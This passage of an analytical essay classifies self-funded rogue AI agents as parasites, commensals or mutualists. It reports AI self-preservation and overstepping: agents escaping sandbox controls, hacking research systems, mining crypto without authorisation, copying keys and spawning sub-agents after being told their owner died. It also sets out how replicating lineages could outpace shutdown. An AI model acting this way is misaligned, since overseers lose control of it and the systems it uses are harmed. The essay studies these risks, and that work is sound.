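# Rogue AI agents that pay for their own compute as parasites, commensals or mutualists

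## What a self-funded rogue agent is and what it depends on

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions such as browsing the web, running code, sending messages and making payments. Every call to the model costs money, which a person or company usually pays. A self-funded agent pays its running costs with money it has obtained itself. For example, an agent might do small programming jobs for strangers online, take its fees in cryptocurrency and use part of them to pay the cloud company whose server it runs on. Once it has saved enough, it could rent a second server, copy its files across and start the copy, which would then look for jobs of its own. Both agents are also rogue if no person or organisation controls them.

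In biology, a parasite leaves its host worse off, a commensal leaves it unaffected, and a mutualist leaves it better off. An agent that runs on stolen computing power ("compute") is a parasite. One that pays the market price is harder to place, and its classification depends largely on what it needs and who supplies it.

The idea of an agent that earns money, pays for its own compute and copies itself comes largely from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) summarises METR's July 2023 version, in which agents make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, spend it on more compute, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. METR did not require that the agent be able to steal its own model or escape a developer's control. *The AI Risk Spectrum*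 (2025) cites METR's 2024 work on rogue replication for the claim that the ability to replicate in this way would let AI systems operate beyond human oversight. It also predicts that copies which earn more or hide better will displace the others until humans can no longer regain control.

### Rogue, self-funded and self-replicating

The scenario combines three properties that can occur separately: self-funding, freedom from human control, and replication. A company might let an agent pay its own cloud bill from its earnings and still be able to switch it off at any moment. Replication has already happened in the laboratory without the other two properties. In the 2025 experiments on self-replication, researchers supplied the machines and gave an AI system the task of copying itself, including its full model parameters, onto another machine and running there.

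An agent is rogue, in the sense used here, if it is outside human control. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) defines rogue AI as AI that has escaped human control and is pursuing its own goals, but a rogue agent doesn't need goals of its own. It could keep following its developer's instruction to "make money" long after the developer had lost interest or lost access to it. It also doesn't need to escape, because people could release it deliberately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes replication that an agent starts on its own initiative from people deliberately releasing self-replicating agents, which it considers the easier route. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports having met people, some of them well funded, who intend to release such agents.

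The clearest recent case of rogue behaviour involved no self-funding at all. In July 2026 several OpenAI models were taking an internal test of hacking skill when they got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely in search of answers to the test. No human had directed them to do so. Agents that were supposed to work separately left one another messages and pooled their computing power. OpenAI's security monitoring picked up the activity on 19 July, and the company later quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever holds them can run it.)

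All that time, the models were running on OpenAI's machines at OpenAI's expense. Ball points out that they didn't copy their weights elsewhere or try to get replacement compute, as would have been sensible if they had been trying to survive a shutdown. Ball therefore calls them rogue but not sovereign. A sovereign agent, in this usage, pays for its own compute, and its weights are not held in any single place where someone could shut it down.

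Some people reject the word "rogue" even for the OpenAI case. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected in KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that humans had chosen to switch off safeguards and that the system had followed its prompt. His objection is fair as a point about blame but less persuasive about control, since the agents spent days doing things that nobody at OpenAI had approved. The company could still stop them once it noticed, but with a sovereign agent it would lose that ability too.

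The meaning of "rogue" shifts a little during Ball's essay, to something closer to "criminal", so that a sovereign agent doing honest work would not count as rogue. The broader sense, which covers any agent outside human control however well it behaves, is more useful for asking whether rogue agents must be harmful, because the narrower sense makes them harmful by definition.

### What can still shut an agent down

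The term "self-sovereign" comes from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), computer scientists in Singapore and Berkeley. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, they define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains itself by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces with no continuing human involvement. It must be able to work without real-time oversight, obtain and spend enough to keep itself running, move or copy itself so that no single actor can easily shut it down, and change its behaviour when conditions change. The definition does not specify whether the agent chooses its own goals, but Qu and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that keep the goals their developers gave them.

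They treat self-sovereignty as a matter of degree, with four levels. The levels differ mainly in who can still stop the agent.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks using accounts and compute that a human sponsor provides | The sponsor ends the process or revokes the agent's credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds and spends its own money, and can expect to cover its costs | The host shuts down the server or closes the account, whatever the agent's balance |
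| 3. Replication-persistent | Rents new servers and transfers its keys, memory and instructions to them | Providers remove copies faster than the agent can start new ones, or conditions change in a way it cannot adapt to |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revises its own strategies, tools and code, and tests the changes | No single company or developer; several acting together, or a lasting loss of income, still could |

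The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for shutdown. At Level 2 an agent can be rich and still vanish when one company closes one account. At Level 3 the thing to be stopped is a lineage, meaning an agent together with the copies descended from it, and Qu and colleagues state the condition for its survival as a race:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

The left side is the rate at which the lineage brings working copies online, and the right side is the rate at which others take them down. If the lineage starts twelve copies a week and providers remove ten, the lineage grows. Each new copy needs a server, which the lineage can rent only if it has a surplus. Anything that cuts its income therefore also slows its replication, even if nobody has located a single copy.

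A self-funded agent also depends on whoever controls its wallet. Qu and colleagues describe two arrangements: each copy has its own wallet and keeps what it earns, or all copies share a wallet that the developer set up. The developer can withdraw the funds from a shared wallet and leave every copy unable to pay for compute, so the lineage funds itself but the developer can still stop it. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer arrangements that give them some of the profit, at least early on.

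The last row of the table describes something that did not exist when Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026. They argued that the components were already available (cryptocurrency wallets, cloud services that software can operate, agents that do paid work), but that agents were still unreliable over long stretches and tended to break things when they modified themselves. Ball, writing later in the year, thought the most advanced systems might well have all the necessary capabilities already, though that would not mean any of them had run unattended for months on its own earnings.

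### Carrying a model or calling one

What an agent must copy to replicate depends heavily on its design. Some agents would carry their own model. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about a terabyte and needs specialised chips to run. The agent can download the weights if the developer has published them, but it would have to steal those of a closed model, like the ones behind OpenAI's products. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* counts both the weights and the hardware as extra barriers for a rogue system at the frontier of capability. If an agent overcomes both, no AI company can cut off its access to the model. It still needs others to supply suitable chips, electricity and a network connection.

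Other agents are little more than a few text files. One example is agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that became popular in early 2026. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another contain its character, aims and notes to itself. They total roughly 50 kilobytes, about a twenty-millionth of the size of the model just described. For reasoning, these agents call a commercial model over the internet. Such an agent is called a "personality self-replicator" if it copies its files to a new server and runs them there. Copying takes seconds and needs only a cheap server.

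A personality self-replicator is light because it doesn't include a model, so it needs a model provider to answer every call as well as a host for its files. A provider that recognises the traffic can refuse to serve it. The agent may then switch to a competitor, or to a company that rents out access to an open-weight model. The effect of a refusal therefore depends on how many providers offer a model good enough for the work, and on whether they refuse together.

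Both designs need a way to pay. Banks require customers to have a legal identity, which an agent lacks, but an agent can control a cryptocurrency wallet by holding its key, and nobody can close the wallet. The wallet is of limited use unless sellers of compute accept cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues list services that already accept it for model calls and a growing number that accept it for servers.

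### Viruses, cells and agents

Organisms also differ in how much of their own reproduction they do themselves. The philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, calls a thing a scaffolded reproducer if it can multiply only with the help of machinery outside itself. A virus, the standard example, enters a cell and causes the cell to copy the virus's genetic material and make the protein coats for new virus particles. A cell depends on its surroundings too, but it contains the machinery that makes the new cell, so Godfrey-Smith calls it a simple reproducer. Collective reproducers, such as animals, have parts that can themselves reproduce. He does not think the boundaries between these categories are sharp.

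A personality self-replicator is very like a virus. It is a short set of instructions that rented machines read and copy. An agent with its own weights carries more of what it needs, but it cannot make a chip or a power supply, so it is also scaffolded. *Why did some viruses evolve to be giants while others did not?* treats the divide between cells and viruses as firm, because cells are physically continuous from parent to offspring, while viruses need to pass on only information. By that stricter test, every software agent belongs with the viruses, however large its files are.

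Something this dependent can still evolve strongly. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, discusses retroviruses such as HIV. The infected cell makes both the RNA and the protein of each new particle, so the parent virus normally contributes no matter to its offspring. Retroviruses still evolve, often in ways that harm people, and Godfrey-Smith counts them among the paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution.

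One might also doubt whether an exact copy of an agent is offspring or just more of the same agent. Some botanists similarly regard a grove of aspens growing from one root system as a single individual. Godfrey-Smith replies that if reproduction required genetic novelty, bacteria would not reproduce when they divide, and a strain that spread through a dish because it could survive a toxin would not count as undergoing natural selection. By the same reasoning, identical copies of an agent are separate individuals if each can earn and replicate independently, while copies that share a wallet are more like a single individual, as the aspens are on the botanists' view.

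A Darwinian population is any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection. Such populations range from paradigm cases, where selection can build complex adaptations, to marginal ones, where it does little. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book, describes the features that distinguish them. In a paradigm case, offspring inherit traits faithfully, members vary a lot, and they compete, in that one's reproductive success comes at the expense of another's. Small changes generally have small effects on success, and differences in success come from the members' own characteristics rather than from luck or location.

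Software agents would have some of these features more fully than others. Copying a file is almost perfectly faithful, so it produces almost no variation until agents edit themselves or people edit them. It is doubtful that small edits would have small effects, since one wrong line can stop a program from working. How much agents compete depends on whether they need the same jobs and servers. Self-funding affects the last feature, the extent to which reproduction depends on what the agents themselves are like. When a sponsor pays, the number of copies depends on the sponsor's budget and preferences, but when agents buy their own servers, those that earn more can afford more copies. Self-funding may therefore bring a population of agents closer to the paradigm end, while leaving each agent as scaffolded as before.

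A virus takes over its cell's machinery and gives nothing in return, whereas a paying agent rents its server from a willing company, which gains revenue and a reason to keep the customer. If that company refuses, the agent can rent from another, so it doesn't depend on any one supplier, but it always needs some supplier and the money to pay. Ball regards this running cost as the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI; other limits would have to come from human institutions. Ordinary malware hardly faces this cost, because the owner of each infected computer pays for the electricity. A lineage that rents all its machines must pay for every copy every month, and the copies it can't pay for stop running.

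## Parasite, commensal and mutualist, and who counts as the host

Biologists classify a relationship between two species by its effect on each of them. Munguia, Ojanguren and colleagues (2009), in *Is Facilitation a True Species Interaction?*, give the usual notation, which has one sign for each party. Parasitism is (+, −), commensalism is (+, 0) and mutualism is (+, +). Applied to a self-funded agent, the first sign is the agent's own. It is positive if the relationship brings the agent compute, or money to buy compute. The second sign belongs to the host, and it depends on a comparison:

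$$\Delta_{\text{host}} = W(\text{with the agent}) - W(\text{without the agent})$$

Here $W$ stands for how well off the host is, and the second sign is the sign of the difference.

An agent helps or harms its host relative to what would have happened without it, which may differ from how things stood before it arrived. Suppose a shop hires an agent to run its advertising and sales then fall by 10%. If a recession would otherwise have cut them by 20%, the agent may well have left the shop better off. The same comparison applies to the seller of compute. A cloud company with idle machines gains a sale when an agent rents one. If every machine is taken and other customers are waiting, the company gains almost nothing, because someone else would have paid the same price.

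### A continuum with a narrow middle

*Parasitism, Commensalism, and Mutualism* (Leung and Poulin, 2008) argues that relationships in nature lie on a continuum rather than in three separate categories, and that a small change in circumstances can move a relationship from one region to another. Pea aphids, for example, can carry bacteria that protect them from parasitic wasps but severely reduce the number of young they produce. The protection may slightly outweigh this loss where wasps are common, but where there are no wasps, the aphid has fewer young in exchange for protection it doesn't need, and the bacteria are closer to parasites.

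Similarly, an agent that guards a company's website for a fee is worth the fee in a month with attacks but a net cost in a month without any, so its classification depends on the period over which we add up its effects.

Whether a species helps or harms its host can also depend on how many of them the host carries. The South African plant *Roridula dentata* traps insects on its sticky leaves but has no enzyme to digest them. A bug that lives on the plant eats the trapped insects and sucks the plant's sap, and the plant absorbs nitrogen from the bug's droppings. In an experiment that Leung and Poulin describe, plants with a moderate number of bugs grew, while plants with none shrank. Plants with a great many bugs shrank about as much, because the loss of sap cancelled the benefit.

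Khadempour, in *A new conceptual framework for host-microbe symbiosis*, says that population density, age and the supply of resources can all shift a relationship, but describes the one between fungus-growing ants and the fungus they farm as always mutualistic. The ants and fungus have evolved together for tens of millions of years. A software agent has no such history with its hosts, and it may also be able to change its behaviour deliberately. A commenter on *persona parasitology*, a LessWrong post about chatbot personas that spread between users, makes this point by separating "evolutionary" from "economic" parasitism. A tapeworm evolved to be a parasite, but a capable reasoning agent can adopt parasitism as a tactic and drop it when something else works better. It might defraud people one month and do honest work the next. "Parasite" therefore describes what an agent does to a particular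 host over a particular period, not a kind of agent.

### Why an effect of zero is hard to prove

Commensalism is the single point on this continuum between harm and benefit. In *Our Current Understanding of Commensalism*, Mathis and Bronstein (2020) define it as no *net* effect on the second species, and observe that ecologists mention it often but have studied it surprisingly little. They think the word covers several different things, including relationships that stay commensal over evolutionary time and occasional outcomes of relationships that usually help or harm the second species.

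Researchers disagree about whether any species is truly unaffected by another living on it. Munguia and colleagues note that a finding of no effect may only mean that researchers missed it. *Reduced aggression and foraging efficiency of invasive signal crayfish* shows how easily this can happen. Crayfish infested with a small worm grew as fast as the others, so anyone who had measured only growth could have called the worm a commensal. But the infested crayfish were also less aggressive and less efficient at finding food, which might make the worm a parasite. Settling the question would take field studies of whether those changes reduce survival or reproduction.

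A host can also mask harm by compensating for it. Leung and Poulin describe deer mice that kept a normal metabolic rate while infected with a fluke because their bodies changed to offset the infection. They also discuss a mathematical model in which hosts evolve to tolerate a parasite so completely that the relationship looks commensal, although the tolerance itself is a considerable burden. Businesses do something similar when they buy defences. Suppose an online shop pays $300 a month for software that stops automated visitors from slowing its site. One more agent then makes no difference that the shop could measure, but the shop would save $300 a month if there were no such agents at all.

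The difficulty is greater still when the host is large. A cloud company whose monthly profit varies by millions of dollars could not detect the effect of one customer who spends $1,000 in its accounts. Drew, Stevens and King (2021), in *Microbial evolution and transitions along the parasite–mutualist continuum*, deal with this by describing commensals as organisms that cause their hosts no "detectable cost". The definition is practical, but it makes the answer depend on how closely someone looks. An agent that takes ten cents a month from each of 10,000 people costs them $1,000 a month, and probably none of them would notice. Anyone who calls an agent commensal should say what they measured, for how long, and how large an effect they would still count as zero. It also helps to add up the small losses before dismissing them.

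### Whose resources the agent lives on

Leung and Poulin treat the host as the party that provides the resources. A tapeworm gets food and shelter from the same animal, so it is usually clear which animal is the host. A self-funded agent gets its machine time from one company, its model calls perhaps from another, and its money from someone who may never deal with either company. Each is a host, and the agent can affect each differently.

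Biologists have a similar problem with parasites that use more than one species, such as the malaria parasite, which lives in both people and mosquitoes. Khadempour solves this by describing the relationship with each partner separately. The table does the same for an agent. It also includes two parties that are not normally hosts, because an agent can harm people without living on them.

| Party | What it supplies to the agent | Usual effect on it | What could change the sign |
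|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | A server, for rent | +, or about 0 if another customer would have taken the server | − if the payment fails or the agent's conduct causes expensive complaints |
| Model provider | Answers to model calls, for a fee | + | − if the agent uses someone else's credentials and the provider has to refund the charges |
| Paying customer | Money, in return for work | + if the work is worth more than its price | − if the work is faulty and the customer finds out too late |
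| Fraud victim | Money, through deception | − | About 0 if a bank refunds the loss, which the bank then bears |
| Owner of stolen compute | Machine time, without consent | − | Close to 0 if the machines were idle and cheap to run |
| Competing worker | Nothing | − if the worker loses jobs or has to charge less | 0 if the customer would have used another AI system anyway |
| The public | Little directly | Close to 0 for one agent | − or + when there are many agents, depending on what they do |

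An incident from early 2026 belongs in the fifth row. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), a research team affiliated with Alibaba found that an agent had attempted unauthorised cryptocurrency mining during training. Mining means using processing power for calculations that a cryptocurrency network rewards with coins. The host was the owner of the compute, which would have been used for a purpose the owner had not approved. The agent did not pay for the machines it was trained on, so it was not self-funding. But an agent that kept the coins it mined could use them to pay a second cloud company the full market price, and would look like an ordinary customer to that company.

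### Three agents with the same compute bill

Suppose three agents each use compute with a market price of $1,000 a month. The thief breaks into a cloud company's machines and pays nothing. The fraudster gets $1,500 by deceiving people and pays its bill out of that. The worker earns $1,500 by doing jobs that its clients value at $2,000. Suppose also that the cloud company has idle machines, that running one for an agent costs the company $400 in electricity and wear, and that the worker's clients would otherwise have gone without the work.

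| Effect per month | Thief | Fraudster | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | −$400 | +$600 | +$600 |
| Fraud victims | 0 | −$1,500 | 0 |
| Clients | 0 | 0 | +$500 |
| Total for everyone except the agent | −$400 | −$900 | +$1,100 |
| Money the agent has left | 0 | +$500 | +$500 |

The thief is a parasite on the cloud company. The worker is a mutualist with both its clients and the cloud company. The fraudster is a parasite on its victims, but it benefits the cloud company as much as the worker does, so someone who looked only at the company's accounts could not tell the two apart.

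The fraudster also does more total harm than the thief, even though it pays its bill, because it takes $500 more than the bill. If it took only the $1,000 it needed, the total would be −$400, the same as for theft, but the victims would bear the loss instead of the company. The gap would still be $500 if the cloud company could have rented the machines to someone else. The thief would then cost the company $1,000 in lost rent and the fraudster would leave it no better or worse off, so the totals would be −$1,000 and −$1,500. These figures leave out the time victims spend trying to recover their money and what other people spend on protecting themselves from fraud.

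The cloud company loses its gain if the fraudster paid with a stolen credit card and the card company later reverses the charge. It has then supplied the machine for nothing and is $400 down, like the thief's host. A cryptocurrency payment would not expose it to this kind of reversal.

Keeping one entry per host shows when an agent harms one host while helping others. If a positive total were enough to make an agent a mutualist, an agent that defrauded a pensioner of $1,000 could qualify by doing enough good work for other people. The total still matters to anyone judging how much harm a population of agents does.

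### Four cases that test the definitions

**Speculative tokens.** Qu and colleagues report that most existing agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets depend on one source of income, typically issuing "meme coins". These tokens have no earnings behind them, and their price depends on what the next buyer will pay. If an agent sells $1,500 worth of them and the price later falls to zero, the buyers as a group have lost $1,500, even if some early buyers sold at a profit to later ones.

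Whether the agent is a parasite on the token's buyers depends partly on what they thought they were buying. People who buy lottery tickets also lose money on average, and many would say the fun was worth it. If the agent described the token honestly and a buyer spent $20 for amusement, it is reasonable to accept the buyer's own judgement and record the effect as zero or a small plus. If the agent invented a business plan or faked demand, the buyers are fraud victims. Many real cases probably lie in between, where buyers knew that most people lose but expected to be exceptions. Counting their losses as harm seems right, since they bought the token to make money and didn't. But this requires a judgement about whose expectations were reasonable, which the biological definitions cannot provide.

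**An honest agent that undercuts human freelancers.** The worker in the ledger had clients with no alternative. In this case, they would otherwise have hired a human freelancer for $1,800, and the freelancer could have used the time on something else worth $1,500. Without the agent, the clients would gain $200 and the freelancer $300. If the agent does the work for $1,500, the clients gain $500 and the freelancer gains nothing, so $300 of gain shifts from the freelancer to the clients. Leaving aside the cloud company's profit, the net gain is the $500 the agent has left after paying for compute.

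The freelancer's loss is real, but the agent doesn't live on anything the freelancer supplies. In biological terms, they are competitors for the same resource, the clients' money. If competing with the freelancer made the agent a parasite, most new businesses would be parasites too. Biologists usually write competition as (−, −), because each competitor would do better without the other. An agent can therefore be a mutualist with all its hosts and still harm other people.

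Qu and colleagues expect this competition to be serious. Self-sovereign agents could work around the clock and copy themselves at low marginal cost, so they might come to dominate online markets for standardised tasks and push down wages. Clients would get faster and more predictable service. Qu and colleagues expect entry-level and mid-level remote programming jobs to suffer most, because many of the tasks are separate pieces of work that a client can check objectively. Work that requires long-term design or close coordination with other people should last longer. Some of the lost work may not be due to rogue agents. If the client would otherwise have used an AI agent that a company controls, the freelancer would have lost the job anyway, and the rogue agent is taking work from the company.

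Agents may also hire people. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a platform where agents can pay humans for tasks in the physical world. They object that agents would be using human labour to keep themselves running, when the purpose of AI was to make people more productive. A person who freely accepts such a paid job is presumably better off for it, so the relationship counts as a plus for that person. Their objection is about who should work for whom, and it could be sound even if every worker gained.

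*The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a forum post, argues that if an open-source agent could cover its costs and earn better returns than other investments, there would be a strong incentive to launch enormous numbers of them. It predicts that the by-products of the agents' schemes would flood the internet. An assessment of a single agent might miss this harm, because one agent could be harmless on its own.

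One possibility is that the harm was there from the start but spread too thinly to notice. A million agents that each buy $1,000 of compute a month add $1 billion to monthly demand. Suppose that other customers spend $20 billion a month and that the extra demand raises prices by 2%. If they keep buying the same amount, they pay $400 million more, or $400 for each agent. If the effect is proportional, the first agent also cost the other customers about $400 a month in total. Spread over ten million customers, that is a few thousandths of a cent each. Much of this is a transfer from customers to the sellers of compute, but the sellers' profit doesn't make up for the loss to customers who can no longer afford the compute they need. Similarly, when wages fall in a freelance market, freelancers lose money and their clients gain.

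The other is that some harm does begin only above a certain number. The volunteers who maintain a piece of free software might welcome one agent that sends them a useful correction each week. If 5,000 agents each send one, the volunteers can no longer read them all, and they may miss the correction that matters or give up, even though no agent has behaved worse than the first. In *Roridula*, too, each extra bug did the same things as the bugs before it, and the plant's gain still disappeared.

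An agent that copies itself makes it important to ask about the whole group. For a lineage of $N$ copies, the effect on a host is

$$\Delta_{\text{host}}(N) = W(N) - W(0)$$

and the effect of one more copy is $W(N) - W(N-1)$. Either can be positive while the other is negative. The volunteers might still be slightly better off with 200 agents than with none, although the 200th made things worse. If the question is whether to remove one copy, the second quantity is the relevant one. For deciding whether to tolerate the lineage at all, the first is more useful, and one should estimate it for the size the lineage is likely to reach.

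A developer puts $12,000 in a wallet, gives an agent the key and tells it to run a small news service. Three months later the developer loses interest, but the agent goes on spending the developer's money at $1,000 a month until it runs out. The agent isn't strictly self-funded, because it didn't obtain the money itself, but from outside it might look the same as an agent that runs on its earnings.

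The developer is the host, and the agent's effect on the developer depends on what would otherwise have happened to the remaining $9,000. If the developer would have taken it back, the agent is a parasite from the fourth month onwards, even though it is following its instructions. If the developer would still like the service to continue, the agent is using the money for its intended purpose. If the developer has lost every other copy of the key, nobody could have recovered the money, so the agent costs the developer nothing. This may be the closest case here to a true commensal, because the agent lives on money its host can no longer use. If the developer has died, the same questions apply to the heirs, who may not know that the wallet exists.

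### Fitness, welfare and profit

A biologist might object that all of this misuses the terms, because the pluses and minuses in biology usually stand for fitness, roughly success in surviving and reproducing. Companies do not reproduce in that sense, and people care about more than how many children they have. For example, a 70-year-old who loses their savings to a fraudulent agent suffers no loss of fitness.

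That example seems a good reason to use a different measure for people. Others who have borrowed the vocabulary have done the same. The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks argue in ScienceAlert that smartphones began as mutualists and have become parasites, and they measure the harm to users by lost sleep, weaker relationships and mood disorders. Boudry and Hofhuis (2018), in *Parasites of the Mind*, define a cultural parasite as a system of false beliefs, shaped by cultural evolution, that subverts its hosts' interests. They reject a definition that would include any piece of culture that lowers biological fitness. Their main example is the belief in witches in early modern Europe.

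A reasonable first measure of gain or loss is profit for a company and welfare for a person, including money, time, health and peace of mind. Replacing fitness with these measures has two drawbacks. There is no common unit for adding a company's profit to a person's distress, so totals across hosts are less reliable than the separate entries. The link to evolutionary theory is also weaker. In biology, a host's loss of fitness can affect the parasite in turn, because a dead host may no longer pass it on. A defrauded pensioner's distress has no such effect on an agent that has already moved on to someone else. The labels can still describe who gains and who loses, but predicting how harmful agents will become requires a separate argument about how a host's losses affect the agent.

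An agent's gain from the relationship is easier to measure than an organism's usually is in biology. Drew and colleagues point out that researchers rarely test whether a supposed mutualist microbe gains anything from its host, and that in some apparent partnerships the host may be exploiting the microbe. For an agent, researchers can check whether the relationship adds to its balance or keeps its server running. Neither measure requires the agent to have feelings or welfare of its own.

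### Whether a paying agent is simply a customer

The other objection is that the biological terms add nothing, because an agent that pays the market price for compute is just a customer of the cloud company. Companies sell to strangers all the time, and nobody thinks of those buyers as symbionts.

This is largely correct for the worker in the ledger. Trade at an agreed price normally benefits both sides, and "customer" is the plainer word for the agent's relationship with the cloud company. But the word describes only that relationship. The fraudster is a customer of the same company on the same terms, so being a customer does not show whether an agent harms anyone else.

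An agent that nobody controls is also harder to hold responsible for damage than most customers are. When a company damages other people's property, a court can usually seize its assets and question its directors. Qu and colleagues note that the law does not recognise AI software as an independent legal actor, and that if an agent has copied and altered itself many times, it may be hard to trace the harm to any human. The seller can still gain from the sale while other people carry a risk that the price doesn't include. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, say economists have yet to work out what institutions markets with such agents would need to work well.

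The cloud company also can't tell from a paid bill how the agent will earn next month's money. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may discover that illegal or barely legal work pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. They think training the agent to respect legal and ethical limits would make a switch to such work less likely but could not rule it out. If the agent did switch, its payments to the cloud company might look the same as before.

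## How self-funded agents have earned money, and at whose expense

An agent funds itself only if its earnings cover everything it spends. Qu and colleagues write this break-even condition as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The left side is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a month. The right side is the total it spends over the same period on model calls (inference), external tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. An agent that exactly breaks even can keep running, but it has no reserve for a bad month.

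Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* gives current prices for fixing bugs with AI. The technology site VentureBeat planted five kinds of bug in one of its own programs and gave each of four models three tries at each bug. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in nine of its 15 tries, and its model calls cost about $29 in all. If every try cost the same, an agent built on Opus that sold 100 such fixes a month would spend about $322 on model calls, including $129 on failed tries. With guessed monthly costs of $20 for a server, $20 for tools and $8 for transaction fees, it would need $370 a month, or $3.70 a fix, to break even. The break-even price would be $9.38 with the more expensive Claude Fable 5.2 and 73 cents with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, although the DeepSeek model succeeded only four times, three of them on the easiest bug.

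Few human programmers would fix a bug for the break-even price of $3.70, but that price assumes 100 paying customers a month and leaves out the cost of finding them. Most self-funded agents have so far failed at finding customers.

### Agents that had to pay to keep running

On 17 February 2026, Sigil Wen, a Canadian engineer, launched Automaton, open-source software that gives an AI agent a cryptocurrency wallet from which it must pay for its own servers and model calls. According to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, the agent can build products, sell services and, if it makes enough profit, copy itself and put money in the copy's wallet. An agent stops when its wallet is empty. According to the launch page, quoted in Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, the first agent was already earning money.

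Wen has published no accounts to support this. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which Wen spoke of thousands of agents running but was vague about which of their strategies made money. He said successful agents, like human traders, don't advertise their methods. He expected most attempts to fail. He was also paying for much of the experiment himself. He loaded server credits $1,000 at a time, the agents used them up within minutes, and he reached the limit on his personal credit cards.

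Two accounts from users are more specific. *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0*, by a programmer who writes as vmxd, describes a 14-day run of what is almost certainly Automaton, since the project's pitch is nearly identical. The agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on model calls and earned nothing. It was writing sales proposals for customers who did not exist, under goals with names like "Create live proposal batch #265". *Surviving as an AI Agent* appeared under the name of Tiphis, an agent that had been running for more than 230 hours on Wen's cloud service. It lists "revenue models that actually work" but doesn't report any income, mentions a remaining balance of $7.61 and asks readers for tips. The agent had started 371 temporary worker agents, all of which had stopped.

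The agents on iLands, a platform that the company PawLogic opened in July 2026, have found a few customers. Users create agents with a personality and a memory, and each agent has tokens that pay for its computing. When the tokens run out, the agent pauses until it earns more or a person adds some. Newmoney, drawing partly on reporting in *Nature*, reports about 80,000 active agents.

On 9 September one of them, called Pip, emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge and Google DeepMind who works on AI ethics. Pip said it was about 12 days old and had enough resources for another two and a half months, and asked for small paid jobs such as portraits or web research. Shevlin posted the email on X. One person who saw it offered Pip a $20 job, and somebody then paid $50 for a text about what being an AI agent is like. Newmoney attributes the $50 to another user, while Smartmania reports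 that Shevlin commissioned the text himself.

Pip's customers got what they paid for, but self-funded agents have also taken up other people's time. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies consciousness, received more than 50 emails from such agents in one week. Most ended by asking for money, as a donation or for work, and Sebo answered none of them. Each email takes only a few seconds to delete, but an agent can write to a thousand more people for almost no money.

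### A $5 book and a $5 prize

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough record of agents trying to support themselves. Its six agents had no assigned task, and each started with $600 and was meant to run until the money was gone. At first one agent woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. None of the six earned enough to keep going, and from 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day.

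On about day 79 an agent called sami collected its essays into a short book, *Living AI: 20 Essays*, and put it on sale. A stranger bought it for $5 on day 85. The $5 was the first money an OpenLife agent had earned outside a task set by the researchers, and it equals a third of one day's allowance. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeats a story from X that five agents ran out of money and sami survived by freelancing. The story leaves out the allowance, without which sami would have stopped too.

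Humans also created accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested. They removed a default instruction telling the agents not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, so the researchers were partly responsible for the agents' interest in surviving. Masumori and colleagues distinguish between doing an assigned job, which a model may do competently, and finding jobs that would keep it running, which it does much less well. This distinction also fits the Automaton run.

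In November 2026 a developer known as Vechen tested what an agent would do without its owner. According to OhmyNews, he told several leading models that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission. One of them, Gemini 4 Neon, checked the bank balance and when its subscription would expire, copied encryption keys to outside storage, opened a cryptocurrency wallet and started about 40 sub-agents. The sub-agents entered online contests for AI systems, including one for a chess program of no more than four kilobytes, and won about $5 in 30 hours.

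Vechen had connected the model to his own software, designed to let agents schedule their own work and rewrite their own code, and a message about a dead owner and an expiring subscription is a strong hint to try to survive. OhmyNews nonetheless treats the episode as an AI acting to survive without any instruction. The model was running on Vechen's account, so the $5 didn't have to pay for 40 sub-agents. It is unclear how the test ended. Vechen wrote that he cut the agent's internet, its cloud access and the site where it earned, "and none of it worked". OhmyNews took this to mean that the agent stopped working, although the English more naturally means that his attempts to stop it failed.

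### Agents told to make money

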